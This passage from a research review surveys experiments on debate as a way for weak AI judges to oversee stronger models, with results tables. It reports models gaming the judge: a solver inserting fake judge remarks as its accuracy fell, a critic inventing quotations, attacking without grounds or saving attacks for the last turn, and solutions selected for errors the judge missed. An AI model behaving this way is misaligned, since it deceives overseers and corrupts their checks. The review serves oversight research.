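None of these studies measured how a judge's effort changes as the argument gets larger. Ought varied the depth of the tree, but only from 0 to 2, and had people judge every step. Parrish and colleagues added a second turn, which gave judges more to read but didn't take them further down a tree. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recorded rounds, words and quotes, but reported averages over stories of similar size. Khan and colleagues always gave their human judges three rounds, as did Carro and colleagues. The recursive debates of Barnes and colleagues went deepest, but there are no accuracy figures for them to compare with the ten-minute limit.

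A tree of depth 2 is too shallow to reveal an exponential saving, even if the judges make no mistakes. With three subclaims under each claim, a judge following one path would still read more than half of the tree. An experiment would have to let debaters choose the path and time judges on trees of several depths, up to about 6, to test whether effort grows with the length of the path or with the size of the tree.

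## Experiments with model judges

Timing judges on debate trees of several depths would take many debates. Model judges make this practical, because a model can read a debate in seconds, and researchers can use questions whose answers they already know. But most researchers who use model judges have instead studied whether a critic helps a weak judge, and what happens when debaters train to persuade that judge.

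### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The first experiment with a model judge dates from 2018. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to recognise a digit from only six of its nonzero pixels. With six randomly selected pixels, the network was right 59.4% of the time.

In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had six. A search program played both sides. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score them. The honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could win with any wrong digit the judge chose. With four pixels, the honest player won 85.2% of the time when the liar had to commit to a digit and 59.7%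 when it didn't, while the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random.

A judge who saw less than 1% of the image therefore did far better when opposing players chose what it saw. This is good evidence that a judge can reach the right answer from a small part of the whole, but the case was very easy. The players couldn't fake a pixel, and the judge had trained on this kind of input. The honest player always knew the right answer and could predict how the judge would react. The judge also added up the evidence from all six pixels, so no single pixel decided the debate as a leaf is supposed to.

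The liar won mostly by falsely claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. Rebuttals in Ought's experiment had the same limitation because they could only be quotes.

### From pixels to text

Language models made it possible to run debates about ordinary questions. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weak judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently work better than having the judge answer the question directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

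In the same year, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate copies of themselves on the QuALITY reading questions, and judges became more accurate. The debaters still had to argue for whichever answer the experiment assigned, which was wrong half the time. In the 2026 experiments, one model usually writes its own solution and another criticises it, which is closer to how a developer would use debate.

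### How much one critique achieves

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how much of a debate the judge needs. Alice, a strong model, solves a problem. Bob, a copy of the same model, says whether he agrees and why, and the two then exchange rebuttals. The judge, a weaker model, reads the problem, the solution and the exchange, and decides whether the solution is correct.

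The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* For comparison, some judges saw only Alice's solution, some also saw her defend it without an opponent, and some saw the solution and one critique but no rebuttals.

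The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 would be right about 61% of the time on the puzzles, but would score only 0.38.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
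| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
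| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

A single critique provided almost all of debate's benefit. In the puzzle and programming settings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94–99% of the time. Accuracy rose as well as macro-F1, which a commenter had worried might overstate debate's benefit. Compared with Alice's unopposed defence, a full debate raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points for both pairs on the puzzles, and by about 8 for the larger Qwen pair on programming.

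Elasky and colleagues also count gpt-oss on mathematics as a success, because its judge did better with debate than with Alice's defence. But the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, so the debate only undid the harm of a one-sided defence.

The Gemini result is the most encouraging for the idea that a judge can settle a hard question through a small check. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet it became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Bob could point to a grid that Alice's rule didn't fit, for the judge to check. In programming, he could give an input on which Alice's program fails. These counterexamples are close to leaves, although the judge could also see the rest of the debate.

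### Judges who take the critic's word

Debate helped in the puzzle and programming tests only if Bob, the critic, was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what he said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see whether it had worked anything out for itself. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge had done so in 78–100% of these transcripts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of them without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, adding a critic lowered the share from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges tended to summarise Bob's criticism instead of testing it.

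The experiment had only five pairings, and in both failures Bob was also no better than the judge, so it can't show which of the two conditions matters more. Even judges who did their own checking depended heavily on Bob. In the successful pairings, their scores were within three percentage points of his. The larger Qwen judge had a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of 0.88 when Bob was right and 0.47 when he was wrong. Some of that gap arises because Bob makes his mistakes on harder questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges accepting a better classifier's answers without much scrutiny.

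This would be a problem in a real debate, where Bob may have a reason to lie. In these experiments he could agree with Alice, and the same commenter objected that the set-up was closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate.

Carro and colleagues did force the debaters to disagree. They gave model judges the same kind of debate that their human judges read, with these results:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
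|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the human judges did. Gemma, a small open model, ended up slightly less accurate than a coin toss. The debates were short, so their length probably didn't cause its poor performance.

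Adding more judges didn't fix this. In another test, Carro and colleagues told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic and others to hold a true one. After a debate, a majority vote of three copies was right 53.8% of the time and a vote of seven was right 56.3% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Copies of a model that share a false belief tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

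### Selecting answers that please the judge

The debaters in these tests had not learned what the judge rewards. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the effect of such learning without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and scored the results. The researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several solutions and checked whether the winners were more often correct. Picking from more solutions imitates longer training because it more strongly favours whatever the judge rewards.

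The experiments used 28 questions from three areas: programming, an older set of ARC puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. On the programming questions, when the judge saw only the solutions, stronger selection made them more convincing but less often correct, because it favored solutions with errors the judge missed. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the Lean proofs, a critique also helped, but a rebuttal made Alice win more often while lowering her accuracy.

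Using the most damaging of ten critiques from Bob instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. Arcadia Alignment thinks the questions may have been too easy for better criticism to matter. To check whether debate helped only because it used more text, the researchers also let Alice think for as long as the longest debate. Debate was still better for programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking was better for Lean proofs.

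The debaters had no hidden space for reasoning, because providing it would have cost more. Bob would therefore announce several flaws, realise that they weren't flaws, and finally reach a real one. By then the judge had good reason to doubt him and might not believe him.

The method needs about 52,500 model calls per question and costs roughly $500. Adding one more turn, with 20 possible replies to every rebuttal, would raise this to about a million calls and $10,000. Deep debates are very expensive to study this way because the researchers have to pay for the whole tree of possible debates.

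### Training the debaters

In a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both Alice, who solves competition mathematics problems, and Bob, her critic. The model learned from the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by inserting fake remarks from the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and then stayed near that peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers.

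Two percentage points is a small gain, but it is more important that accuracy lasted as training continued. On a problem with no answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

This worked only when the judge had little to read. When Bob could write as much as he liked, he won almost every debate with long attacks, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Debates are usually kept short to save the judge effort, but here the limit also kept the verdicts accurate. However, it may leave Bob too little space to explain a subtle mistake.

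The study also departs from the theory by having the judge rule on Alice's final answer rather than her reasoning. Suppose she forgets one case in a proof but still arrives at 42, and Bob points out the gap. In the theory, that one gap is enough for Alice to lose, but in this experiment the judge still has to find out whether 42 is right, and may have to solve the whole problem to do so. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

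They also trained Bob with the true answers to see how good a critic he could become. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but learning to convince the judge was slower and harder.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models, using Qwen3-30B as the debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to make harsh, unfounded attacks. In a version with four turns, he would first say that the solution looked right and then condemn it in the last turn, when Alice could no longer answer. In one run, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

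Alice kept improving anyway, because she still had an incentive to give her best solution. So bad verdicts can still be useful in training, as long as good answers do better than bad ones on average. But they wouldn't help someone check whether a particular answer was correct.

Kenton and colleagues think their results were better partly because their models had more left to learn. Wells and colleagues used problems that their debaters could already mostly solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the debaters by limiting how long they could reason.

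The most discouraging result comes from *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on reasoning tasks with long texts. In this game, Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims. Although the rewards followed the theory, the players never learned to reason truthfully. They either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, where Bob might, for example, give every subclaim the same probability.

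Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between incentives and training. The theory identifies strategies that players would have no reason to abandon, but ordinary training moves in small steps and may never reach them. One failed attempt doesn't prove that training can't work. But evidence that prover-estimator debate can work in practice would be especially valuable, because it is the protocol with the best theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments.

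### Do more rounds help?

These studies seem to disagree about whether a judge should hear more than one critique:

| Study | What the longer debate adds | Debaters | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Rebuttals from both sides | Ordinary models | No measurable change |
| Arcadia Alignment | A rebuttal from Alice | Selected to please the judge | Better on programming and puzzles, worse on Lean proofs |
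| Kenton and colleagues, usual judge | A rebuttal from Alice | Trained | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | A rebuttal from Alice | Trained | More accurate verdicts and solutions |
| Wells and colleagues | A rebuttal from Alice and a last word from Bob | Trained | Bob saves his attack for the end |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from whether the debaters were under pressure to please the judge. Elasky and colleagues used ordinary models, whose mistakes are mostly honest, and Bob can report an honest mistake in a single critique. Selection and training produce solutions and critiques that are meant to get past the judge, so a reply has more to correct. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates without training.

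The benefit of letting Alice reply also depends on how much room the judge has to improve. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. Bob exploited this by inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the question. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though her replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With this extra turn, the weakened judge produced solutions almost as accurate as those the usual judge produced without it. The usual judge gained nothing from a reply because it was already performing well.

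But more argument doesn't always help a weak judge. Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, scored 0.63 on mathematics after one critique and 0.58 after a full debate. The results may differ because Kenton and colleagues took a capable model and stopped it from thinking, while Qwen3-4B made elementary arithmetic mistakes even when it did check.

Who speaks last could also matter. Alice spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' longer debates and could answer Bob's false accusations, whereas Bob spoke last in Wells and colleagues' and nobody could answer him. This is a guess, because none of the studies changed only the order of speakers. It also wouldn't explain why Alice's rebuttals did harm on the Lean proofs.

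Whatever the explanation, the extra rounds in these debates didn't add depth, because they were about the same solution. Even if one critique is enough for a programming problem, it may not be enough for an argument with a million steps.

### What checking costs both sides

The debate experiments report accuracy but provide little information about how much extra work the debaters must do to save the judge effort. Ziyi Guan and colleagues measured the time each side spent in their rewinding experiments, in which a verifier questions a single prover.

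The image classifier in their tests was a rebuilt version of the digit recogniser from 2018. The task was to show it many random six-pixel views of one image and report whether a majority of its verdicts favoured a given digit. The number of verdicts that the verifier had to look up barely changed with the number of views, but the running times did:

| Number of views | Computing the answer directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
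|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 1 million | 0.24 ms | 0.95 ms | 15 ms |
| 4 million | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms | 58 ms |
| 17 million | 3.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 227 ms |
| 67 million | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 912 ms |

The break-even point of about seven million views lies between the third and fourth rows. On a small task of 256 views, verifying took about 7,000 times as long as direct computation. The prover's time settled at about 60 times that of direct computation.

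At the largest size, the verifier saves 13.6 milliseconds and the prover spends 912. This is worthwhile only if a second of the verifier's time is worth more than about 67 seconds of the prover's, which could easily be true if the verifier is a person and the prover is a computer. The prover's overhead would also be smaller in a realistic case, where every verdict is a fresh call to a large model instead of a table lookup, because the prover and the direct computation would both spend most of their time on those calls.

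This task didn't need a prover because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the majority from about 76 random views. The method becomes useful when a computation does something more complicated with the verdicts than take a majority, or uses earlier verdicts to decide what to ask next. The researchers also chose images on which the majority was fairly clear, and they didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state. The measurements are therefore good evidence of how much work the procedure takes, but not of how often real tasks would suit it.

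### Showing the judge only the last claim

No published experiment with model judges seems to have tested whether judging one path can replace judging the whole tree. Researchers would have to either show the judge only the last subclaim of a recursive debate or make the tree deeper while keeping the amount the judge reads the same.

The proposer-critic experiments gave the judge both the solution and the criticism, so nobody can tell whether the decisive claim alone would have been enough. Debates also usually have a fixed length. For example, every debate in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) has six turns, in which two models argue about who committed the crime in a detective story.

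The closest thing to a test in which the judge reads a fixed amount is a new version of the pixel game, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*. The judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells in both debate and consultancy, which makes the comparison fairer than the 2018 one with random pixels. But the hidden part of the image is always the same size. Dividing the images into 144 or 576 cells while still showing the judge only four would begin to test whether a fixed amount of reading is enough as the total amount of material grows. Even then, cells would differ from subclaims, because a cell can be understood without reading other cells.

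Unlike a person, a model can judge the same debate twice without remembering the first time. Researchers could show it the whole path in one run and only the last claim in another, and any difference in accuracy would show how much the judge depends on the earlier claims. Repeating this at depths 2, 4 and 6 would show whether that dependence grows with the depth of the tree. The researchers would first need debaters who can break a problem down that far. Arcadia Alignment plans to look for protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler subclaims.
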